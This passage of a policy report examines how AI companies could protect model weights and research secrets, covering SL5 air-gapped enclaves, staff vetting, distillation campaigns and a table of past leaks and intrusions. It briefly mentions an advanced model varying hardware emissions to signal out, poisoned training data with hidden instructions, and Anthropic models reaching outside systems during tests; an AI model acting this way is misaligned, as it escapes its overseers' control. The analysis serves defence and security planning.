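Outside the enclaves, researchers can try out programs that have not been through full human review, because those programs have no direct access to the weights.

Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not network them directly. Anything too large for the outbound limit travels between them on encrypted drives.

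The SL5 network can run between sites. At each end of such a link, traffic passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one device has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other should still keep the traffic unreadable. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified information with commercial products. The separation between sites depends on encryption because the cable runs outside the guarded buildings. OpenAI's complaint that the word "airgap" hides compromises is partly fair here, although the draft states this compromise explicitly.

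### Shielded rooms and vetted staff

The draft requires all equipment on the SL5 network, including the researchers' terminals, to be in an area it calls a Red Zone. These areas follow the construction rules for rooms where US officials handle sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, and windows are banned unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Phones, cameras, microphones and anything wireless must stay outside.

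Shielding in the structure stops radio signals from getting out, and separate power conditioning prevents an outsider from learning anything by measuring the electricity supply. The enclave's computers also sit in shielded racks, which are specified to reduce signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues want this extra layer because a spy might pick up the computers' emissions, and an advanced model might vary them deliberately to send a message. Where traffic from an enclave leaves the Red Zone, for example to reach a neighbouring building, the cable runs through a hardened conduit with alarms, even though the traffic is encrypted.

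Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what they can reach. The draft gives these examples of how the demands increase:

| Level | Examples of what the company requires |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, notice of travel |
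| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems, limits on later employment |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve sensitive operations on a protected model, and for operations on the weights at least one of them must be a SenL-5 "custodian". Anthropic also requires a second person to approve access to weights, but the draft also requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone below SenL-5 needs a constant escort from someone at that level.

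This last rule may be hard to follow in practice. Every terminal is in a Red Zone, so taken literally, the rule would require each researcher to have either the highest clearance, SenL-5, or an escort all day. Yet SenL-5 is meant for the custodians of the weights, who would presumably be few. The June revision of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* rule covers only unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would affect far fewer people. But the June text of the Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for the whole Red Zone. A company would need to know which version applies before deciding how many people to vet.

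### One model's path through the design

An air-gapped network still needs data from outside to train new models. Text, images and code first arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Detection software checks them for material designed to attack an AI model, such as poisoned training examples or hidden instructions. Data that passes can move into the closed network. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The company records which version of the detection software checked which data, so that it can recheck old data when the software improves.

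Engineers write the training program on the SL5 network. After testing the program, the company signs it and sends it into the enclave, where the chips verify the signature before running the program. During training, the chips encrypt the data they exchange, so tapping a cable between them reveals nothing useful. The finished weights stay in the enclave.

A researcher in San Francisco can then use the model from a terminal in a Red Zone there. The question travels over the doubly encrypted link to the enclave in the data centre, where the model answers it. To stay under the outbound limit, the enclave may remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send back only the result. Examining the model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights, so this analysis has to run inside the enclave as signed code.

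The hardest case, and the draft's main one, is a model that does AI research. It will constantly write new code, and people can't review and sign every program. Under the draft, the model's experiments therefore run outside the enclave, on low-privilege machines on the SL5 network. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model could send out only a general plan, which a less capable model on the SL5 network would turn into an experiment. This would reduce outgoing data and keep unreviewed code away from the weights, though the weaker model might do the work less well.

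Suppose the company wants a copy of the model at a second data centre. The full set of weights is far too large for the outbound limit, so staff would carry it to the other enclave on encrypted drives, under guard. Training one model across several sites would require repeated transfers of this kind, which the authors say may make such training infeasible.

A thief would find few easy places to intervene along this path. Someone who got into the San Francisco office could query the model but not download it. The path is most exposed at the start, because the company deliberately brings in huge quantities of outside data there.

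### Why the work has to start years ahead

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it does not ask them to operate at that level now. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a range of three to six months.

Six months is only realistic if the slow work is already done. Builders have to install much of the shielding during construction. Chip makers need years to develop security features and have to include them before the design goes to the factory, so AI companies have to request them while the chip is still being designed. AI companies also need time to set up a vetting programme and clear enough staff. A company that waited until its models were dangerous would have to either pause its work for years or continue without the protection.

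A 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, supports the need for a long lead time. It suggested that SL5 could take five years of research and development, which points to 2029. It also called for massive investment and warned that companies' incentives do not favour paying for it.

Thiergart and colleagues cite two forecasts to show when SL5 will be needed. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. If the second forecast is right, SL5 will be needed before the first SL5 facilities are due.

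Nobody has yet shown that a company could make the switch in six months. A rehearsal would be better evidence than the draft, and some preparation is under way. According to Thiergart's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies.

### Government help and a national effort

RAND thought that companies would probably need help from the national security community to carry out all of its SL5 measures. The draft describes this need as greatest in vetting, because a company can use only sources lawfully open to private employers, while a government can draw on its own investigators and records. It suggests three ways to narrow the gap: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal powers.

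The June revision gives this more weight. The March text called for every employee to fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form. The June text drops that wording and describes two paths. In one, the company partners with the government, which investigates staff and decides whom to clear. In the other, the company runs the five-level system itself. The SL5 Task Force says the first path gives the strongest assurance but may require new legislation. The second can begin without the government, though government information would help greatly.

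Governments could also supply equipment. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. A federal programme that vets chip makers is closed to private companies without government contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology has mentioned research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

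Nevo proposes a national "sprint" to reach SL5, which would go further than helping individual companies. Nevo argues that AI security is a national concern because AI is becoming part of America's economy, defence and critical infrastructure. The 2024 talk also favoured a partnership between government and industry, partly because companies lack the incentive to pay for this level of security alone, but cautioned that government involvement has its own risks.

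### Questions the authors leave open

Thiergart and colleagues list three questions that could change the design, one of which is whether private vetting can ever be good enough. An air gap pushes attackers towards recruiting insiders, so the design depends heavily on vetting, the part companies are least equipped to do. Laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard as Americans.

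Foreign citizens are a pressing case because AI companies recruit worldwide. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues against both ignoring the risk and excluding foreign researchers. It notes that firms with export-controlled technology have for decades managed foreign employees' access through written plans that include vetting as a key part. AI companies could adapt those plans, but the plans were not designed to stop a billion-dollar spying operation, so they would be only a starting point for SL5.

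It is also uncertain whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content in imported data. The authors say that today's best methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that breakthroughs are needed. Human reviewers don't make up for this because they mainly see what the software has already flagged, so a well-hidden attack would go straight through to training. The limits on outgoing data would still make it hard to steal the weights afterwards, but they would not stop a poisoned model from quietly spoiling the company's research.

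The third concerns long-distance links. The authors are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect such a link from a leading state. They raise this mainly because it affects training across several sites, but it also matters for remote offices. If the links turned out to be unsafe, researchers might have to move to the data centre.

The draft also leaves smaller questions open, including the figure for the outbound limit and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It lets a company's own security chief certify that a facility meets the rules, but questions whether self-certification means much compared with government approval. That doubt is reasonable, given how far company statements about current security already differ from outside estimates.

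### Objections to the design

Experts were arguing about the main elements of this design before the draft was written. SL5 would be a waste of money if SL3 is enough, as some of them told RAND, or if nothing can hinder the most capable states. But the draft doesn't promise complete protection, and a design that made theft slower and easier to detect would have some value even if it sometimes failed.

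The experts also had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Supporters called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while critics thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The dispute matters for the draft, which treats the limit as the last defence if all the others fail. The draft's partial answer is to move data-heavy work into the enclave, so that only small results have to leave. It acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

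The most controversial measures in RAND's interviews were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. The draft includes many of these, such as the ban on interactive coding and the escorts. To limit the damage, the draft leaves researchers a larger network where they can experiment more freely. Whether that is enough depends on how much of their work needs direct access to the weights. Someone who mostly asks a model questions would notice the enclave much less than someone who studies the model's internal workings.

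In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, which is consistent with the Task Force's own target of 2028 or 2029. Both imply that no company can have this protection soon. For the models they are training now, companies can choose between better access checks on a connected network and partial isolation, such as a separate cluster that blocks outside traffic but lacks the shielded building and vetted staff.

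## The case that isolation misses the main risks

Access checks and isolated networks both mainly protect the files that hold a model's weights. Some researchers and officials worry more that a rival might learn how a company builds its models, or copy a model's abilities through its answers. Others worry more that the company itself might misuse a powerful model without outsiders knowing. These critics still want companies to protect their weights, so each argument may count against isolation or may only show that companies need other protections as well.

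### Techniques that fit in a conversation

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", their term for unpublished techniques and know-how for designing a model, training it, improving it after training or running it more cheaply. The term excludes weights and raw data.

These techniques are valuable because they save computing power. From 2012 to 2023, the amount needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of techniques could build an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. That would especially help Chinese companies, because the US restricts their access to advanced chips.

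Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, compared with RAND's 38 for weights. Because techniques are so scattered, a thief can target the least guarded place, and sometimes a brief conversation or a glance at a screen is enough. The experts said that even the attention mechanism, which today's language models depend on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

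The size of the weights gives them some protection, but a valuable technique can be very small. The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Sometimes an employee reveals too much in a conference talk, so no attack is needed.

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. It sets out five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and a divided network. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These restrictions would probably disrupt research more than protecting weights does, because they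 must cover everyday conversations and documents.

The study is a reason not to spend nearly the whole security budget on the weight enclave, though weights should still be isolated. A company has to protect its weights to an appropriate level before it can protect its techniques, partly because the weights can reveal some of those techniques. The top levels also call for shielded buildings much like those in the SL5 draft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might choose level 4 for weights and only level 2 for techniques if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. But attacks through people are so easy that a company should have good evidence before making that choice.

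### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual training examples to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

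US officials say Chinese companies do this on a far larger scale. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

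According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through official endpoints, cloud providers and resellers. They also used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. If one route was blocked, software switched to another. The companies tested the models' answers for signs of tampering by the American provider.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies watch for unusual accounts and traffic, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that the provider would not tell the user about the change. If a company mistook an outside safety tester for a distiller, the tester would be measuring a worse model than the real one.

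China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In private talks that July, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

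Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Many Chinese researchers describe using it in their own papers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers have done the same with answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The specific accusations are less certain. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for such claims about Moonshot's latest model. The advisory later said Moonshot had trained this model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. At least one detail of the advisory looks wrong. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,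 came out later in 2025.

The larger dispute is over how much distillation explains China's progress. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These factors are hard to separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's low training costs at least partly to better techniques, including distillation. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data gained through distillation.

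tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, take a middle position, calling distillation's influence "plausibly significant". They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies depend heavily on answers from American models, they would have less to learn from when the newest models stayed private. So the more distillation explains, the more a company can slow its rivals by keeping a model unreleased.

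For an unreleased model, this argument mostly supports isolation, because an air gap stops outsiders from sending the model the questions they would need to distil it. The risk returns when the company lends the model to partners or opens an endpoint for them. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation then, and neither does a cap on outgoing data that is meant to catch huge files. A billion tokens of English text take up only about four gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model's weights. The company would have to limit who can question the model and how many questions they can ask.

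### Powerful models behind closed doors

The third argument is that secrecy is itself a danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the non-profit AI Futures Project, made this case in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). AGI here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo guessed that a leading AI capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer, because their security would improve, automated research would involve fewer people, and their leaders would fear a public backlash or a government shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI could be trusted, while a similarly small group of executives and officials decided which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to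 consult many outside experts for fear of leaks.

In those conditions, Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was an AI whose goals or behaviour differed from what its makers intended, without their realising it. Even if the AI worked as intended, the few people who controlled it might have unprecedented power.

Kokotajlo also doubted that secrecy would work against foreign rivals. The Manhattan Project hid its work from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he feared it would speed up a race, but he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway.

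In October 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, published *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), which argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. An air gap does not remove this need, since a company can also misuse a model on an isolated network.

A company can tell the public what its models can do, or hide it, whether or not its network is air-gapped. Most of Kokotajlo's proposals would therefore work with either kind of network. Companies would publish their best internal test results and a safety case, a documented argument that the model is not endangering people. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without company approval. Kokotajlo also wants to keep the weights away from terrorists, so his argument is not a case for leaving them exposed.

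One proposal does conflict with an air gap. Kokotajlo suggested that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. Under the SL5 draft, people can query a protected model only from inside a guarded building, and the company would struggle to vet and host that many guests. Online access would solve this, but it would break the air gap and give anyone trying to distill the model thousands of accounts to steal or borrow. Evaluators working inside the company don't need an outside connection, but there are far fewer of them.

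The rules that come with isolation can also weaken oversight. The SL5 draft's staff monitoring, phone ban and limits on later employment would hinder spies, but they could also discourage a worried employee from taking evidence to a regulator. Government involvement might make this worse. Kokotajlo predicted that a president persuaded to help keep a project secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. A national security effort like the one Nevo proposes would therefore need a protected way to report concerns to someone outside the project.

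Strict access checks produce detailed records of who used a model and when. A regulator with the power to read those records could learn more than it could from a company with looser controls. But neither an air gap nor zero trust gives anyone outside the company that power, and oversight depends on someone outside having it.

Demands for openness also conflict with RAND's advice on protecting techniques. The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026 would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms-control deal in which the US and China jointly regulate advanced AI, and Lawfare, in an interview with Kokotajlo, described "tremendous transparency around AI research" between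 the two countries. RAND's highest security levels are meant to keep valuable techniques from states like China.

A company could reduce the conflict by publishing test results and safety arguments while keeping its methods secret. Kokotajlo thinks safety arguments would not help rivals move faster. Publishing this material might satisfy the public, but inspectors under a US–China agreement would probably need to see some of the methods too.

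### What a rival gains from stolen weights

Supporters of isolation can answer all three arguments by pointing out that stolen weights hand over the whole model at once, and that nobody can undo the theft. Other losses give a rival less, or require more work before they are useful:

| What the rival takes | What it provides | What the rival still needs | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
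| The weights | The complete model, including abilities nobody has tested | Computing power to run it | Nothing that disables the copy |
| A large set of answers | Some of the model's skills | Another model to train, and computing power | Block further requests |
| A technique | A better or cheaper way to build models | Researchers, data and computing power | Try to stop it spreading further |

AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A distiller also has to keep querying the model, which gives the company a chance to notice and block access. Someone who steals the weights can study the model indefinitely without contacting the company again.

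The theft of weights can't be undone, but neither can a rival's learning a technique or collecting a model's answers. Weights differ because they give a thief much more and leave much less work to do. Preventing their theft therefore matters most against groups that could run a dangerous model but could never build one, including the terrorists Kokotajlo has in mind.

The reply is weaker when the rival is a state with its own AI companies. A stolen model may be out of date within months, while a good technique can improve every model the state builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. For a state with enough chips and researchers, the longest-lasting techniques could be worth more than any single set of weights. But the company would still have reason to isolate the weights, because a state could use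 the stolen model immediately, for instance for cyberattacks or to speed up its AI research.

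## How unreleased models have been exposed so far

Supporters of access checks expect losses through accounts, suppliers and services. Supporters of air gaps worry most about state spies, and critics of both expect techniques and answers to leak instead. The short public record gives some evidence on who is right.

As of early December 2026, no leading AI company has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied its model weights. In the two best-known leaks of model weights, the company had itself given the files to outsiders.

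### Weights that approved recipients passed on

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. The company said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it still thought sharing the models with researchers struck the right balance. In July it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

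In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral offered only through an endpoint. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed copy of an old model and said it carried a watermark, which can help a company work out whose copy leaked.

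### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. According to *The New York Times*, which first reported the theft in July 2024, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

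The Google case involved an insider, the software engineer Linwei Ding, who began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to US prosecutors, Ding copied material into the Notes app on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped Ding avoid detection. Meanwhile, Ding was building an AI company in China.

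Google discovered the early uploads only around the end of 2023, when it searched its network records after learning that Ding had presented the new company to investors in Beijing. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Google had pioneered zero trust with BeyondCorp, but for a year it failed to detect theft by an employee with a valid login and an approved laptop. Investigators later used Google's records to reconstruct the theft.

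### Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026

On 26 March 2026, a *Fortune* reporter told Anthropic that anyone could read its unpublished web documents. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports close to 3,000 exposed files. They were in an outside publishing tool that the company used for its website. The tool made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the tool could list and open the files without logging in.

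One file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, the draft described training as complete and the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, and it included a plan to give defenders early access. Another file described a retreat at an English country hotel where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities, information that would have helped anyone hoping to spy on a demonstration.

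Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the documents. Anthropic closed public access the same day but did not say how long the files had been open. It blamed human error in setting up the tool. It said the files were early drafts and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Even if so, rivals and spies could still learn from the drafts that the model existed, what it could do and who would get it first.

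Five days later Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had uploaded the original code to NPM, a public library of software, when it meant to upload only the finished program. About 500,000 lines in 1,900 files became public, and a post on X drew attention to them. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version of the tool in February 2025.

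The leak contained half a million lines of code, but no weights, customer data or credentials. It exposed the "harness", the software that gives the model instructions for using other programs and sets limits on its behaviour. Much of what makes Claude Code useful is in the harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own product. The code also contained further evidence of the coming model. Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this and called the leak a packaging error, "not a security breach", but if the normal checks did run, they failed to catch the error.

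### Strangers using Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. A handful of people in a private online forum began using the model the same day, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a Discord channel for collecting information about unreleased models.

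The group needed the model's address and permission to use it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed the address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they knew this pattern from data other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They got permission, in the form of an API key, through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The contractor's access was the more serious weakness, because an easily guessed address does little harm if the system behind it verifies each user's identity.

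The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, and it reportedly still had access when the story came out on 21 April, two weeks after the access began. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

Little is known about the outcome of the investigation. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a 28 April bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, says that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other access-control problems. Citing public reporting, it puts the number of people involved at three. The bulletin dates the model's release to 14 April, a week after the actual date, so its details deserve some caution.

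Anthropic's statement referred to a report of the access, which suggests that the company did not notice it first. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) called the route predictable. It quoted IANS faculty member Jake Williams, who argued that if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic implied, failing to have excellent detection would be "wildly irresponsible". But the group may have been hard to spot. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had avoided offensive tasks, apparently to escape notice. Monitoring for hacking requests would miss users like these, but checking who was sending the requests might have caught them.

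David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably already had access, and that each addition made a leak more likely. Anthropic expanded the programme anyway, and by June it planned to bring the total to about 200 groups, with the new ones spread over 15 countries (Insurance Journal, 2026).

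### Cathedral's test intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its own AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral, founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The agents needed less than 12 hours, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

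凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*, says that Cathedral's agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. They reached meeting records, details of pay and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers did not touch customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights.

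Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which the 12-hour figure seems to leave out. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the *Post*'s request and judged the problem significant. He said that outside applications cause trouble for companies everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

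By Anthropic's account, its own software held out for days, while its suppliers' software failed within hours. The intrusion also reached staff conversations of the kind that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned can leak valuable techniques.

### What would have stopped each case

The answers below apply to a company that air-gaps its own copy of the weights and leaves its office systems connected. Those in the zero-trust column are based on the most useful single rule.

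| Case | Would an air gap around the weights have stopped it? | Would a specific zero-trust rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | No. Meta chose to hand out copies, and isolating its own copy would not have protected those. | Only partly. Under least privilege, researchers who just wanted to question the model would have received an endpoint, but others needed the files. |
| Mistral, 2024 | No. The leaked copy came from a customer's employee. | Probably, if the customer could have worked through an endpoint and so never held the files. |
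| OpenAI forum, 2023 | No. The forum was separate from the systems that held the models. | Perhaps. If each account could open only its own team's discussions, the intruder would have seen less. |
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | No. The files described chips and software, and the engineer worked with such material. | Perhaps. A ban on uploads to personal cloud accounts would have closed this route, though an insider could have photographed the screen. |
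| Mythos drafts, 2026 | No. The drafts were in a website tool. | Yes. A rule that nobody opens an unpublished file without logging in would have kept the public out. |
| Claude Code, 2026 | No. The company publishes this software for customers to install. | Probably not. The upload came from the company itself, and the missing safeguard was an effective check on what the package contained. |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, but Anthropic's partners could not have used the model remotely either. | Yes. A key that worked only for a named person on an approved device would have been useless to the rest of the group. |
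| Cathedral, 2026 | No. The agents entered sales, personnel and IT systems. | Probably. If each outside application had only narrow, temporary permissions, a flaw in one would have exposed much less. |

An air gap would have stopped only one of the eight cases, and it would also have ended Project Glasswing's remote access. Zero-trust rules do better, which supports the case for access checks. But most of the useful rules are old and well known. Anthropic already had strict approval rules for its weights when it left its drafts open to the public. Those rules did not cover the publishing tool, the contractor or the sales software, and a company has to find every such system before an outsider does.

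Past incidents also support the critics who worry about techniques being exposed. The OpenAI intruder, the Google engineer and the Claude Code leak exposed knowledge about how to build AI systems, but not weights. In the Google case, that knowledge helped launch a company in China.

Supporters of air gaps want them to defend against the top-priority operations of powerful states, and no publicly known case involves such an operation. Air gaps did badly in the table partly because those attackers are the least likely to appear in it, so these cases don't show that air gaps are unnecessary.

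### Why the record is incomplete

Most of these cases are known because someone made them public. Strangers posted the LLaMA and Mistral files for anyone to download, the Discord group demonstrated its access to a journalist, and Cathedral wrote a report. A spy who copied a model would not publicize it, so the known cases may leave out thefts of that kind.

The lack of confirmed thefts provides little reassurance, because companies may not notice when their weights are stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that a company notices one theft in five. If spies stole its weights twice, and the chance of noticing was independent each time, there would be a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the company noticed neither theft, and the public would see the same clean record as if nobody had tried. If the company noticed nine thefts in ten, the chance of missing both would be only 1%, so a clean record would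 be much stronger evidence that no thefts had occurred. Nobody outside the companies knows which detection rate is closer to the real one.

Lindner argued that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China already had. The suspicion is reasonable, since China has better spies than a Discord group, but there is no direct evidence for it. One of the group's members worked for a contractor, and the group's success doesn't show that anyone else used the same route.

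Companies also miss incidents in their own records. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own, Anthropic began searching its test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached outside systems (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). The search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company came across the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

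One company's disclosure led another to look for similar incidents, and preparing for an outside reviewer turned up what the first search had missed. Had neither happened, the public count of such incidents at Anthropic might still be zero. These incidents had also left written records, which a careful thief would try to avoid leaving.

A company that discovers an incident may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about its forum, so the companies that disclose least can look safest. Four of the eight cases concern Anthropic, and those four all date from 2026. That may reflect weak security outside its core systems, but Anthropic also runs a bounty programme, publishes long reports on its own failures and had a model that many people were curious about that spring. A rival with no public incidents may have had better defences, less attention or fewer people willing to talk.

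The law fills only part of this gap. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might never qualify. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, though those reports need not become public.

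A company could improve its disclosure by first stating when each exposure began, when it ended and who noticed it. Outsiders could then see how long intruders usually stay and how often the company finds them itself. The company should also report near misses, because a break-in that stopped one step short of the weights shows which defences failed. Details that would help another attacker could go to a regulator in confidence.

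Companies should also explain what their logs cover. After the Mythos Preview story, Anthropic said it had no evidence of wider access. Such a statement is stronger if the company records every request to its protected systems and keeps those records for years than if it records only a few.

The most useful figure would come from drills. A company could hire a team to try to steal a dummy weight file, without warning its security staff, and publish how many attempts the staff caught and how quickly. This would replace the invented one-in-five rate with a measured one. Real spies would probably evade detection more often than the hired team, so the measured rate would be an upper limit on the share of real thefts the company notices.

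## Can limits on outgoing data keep the weights in?

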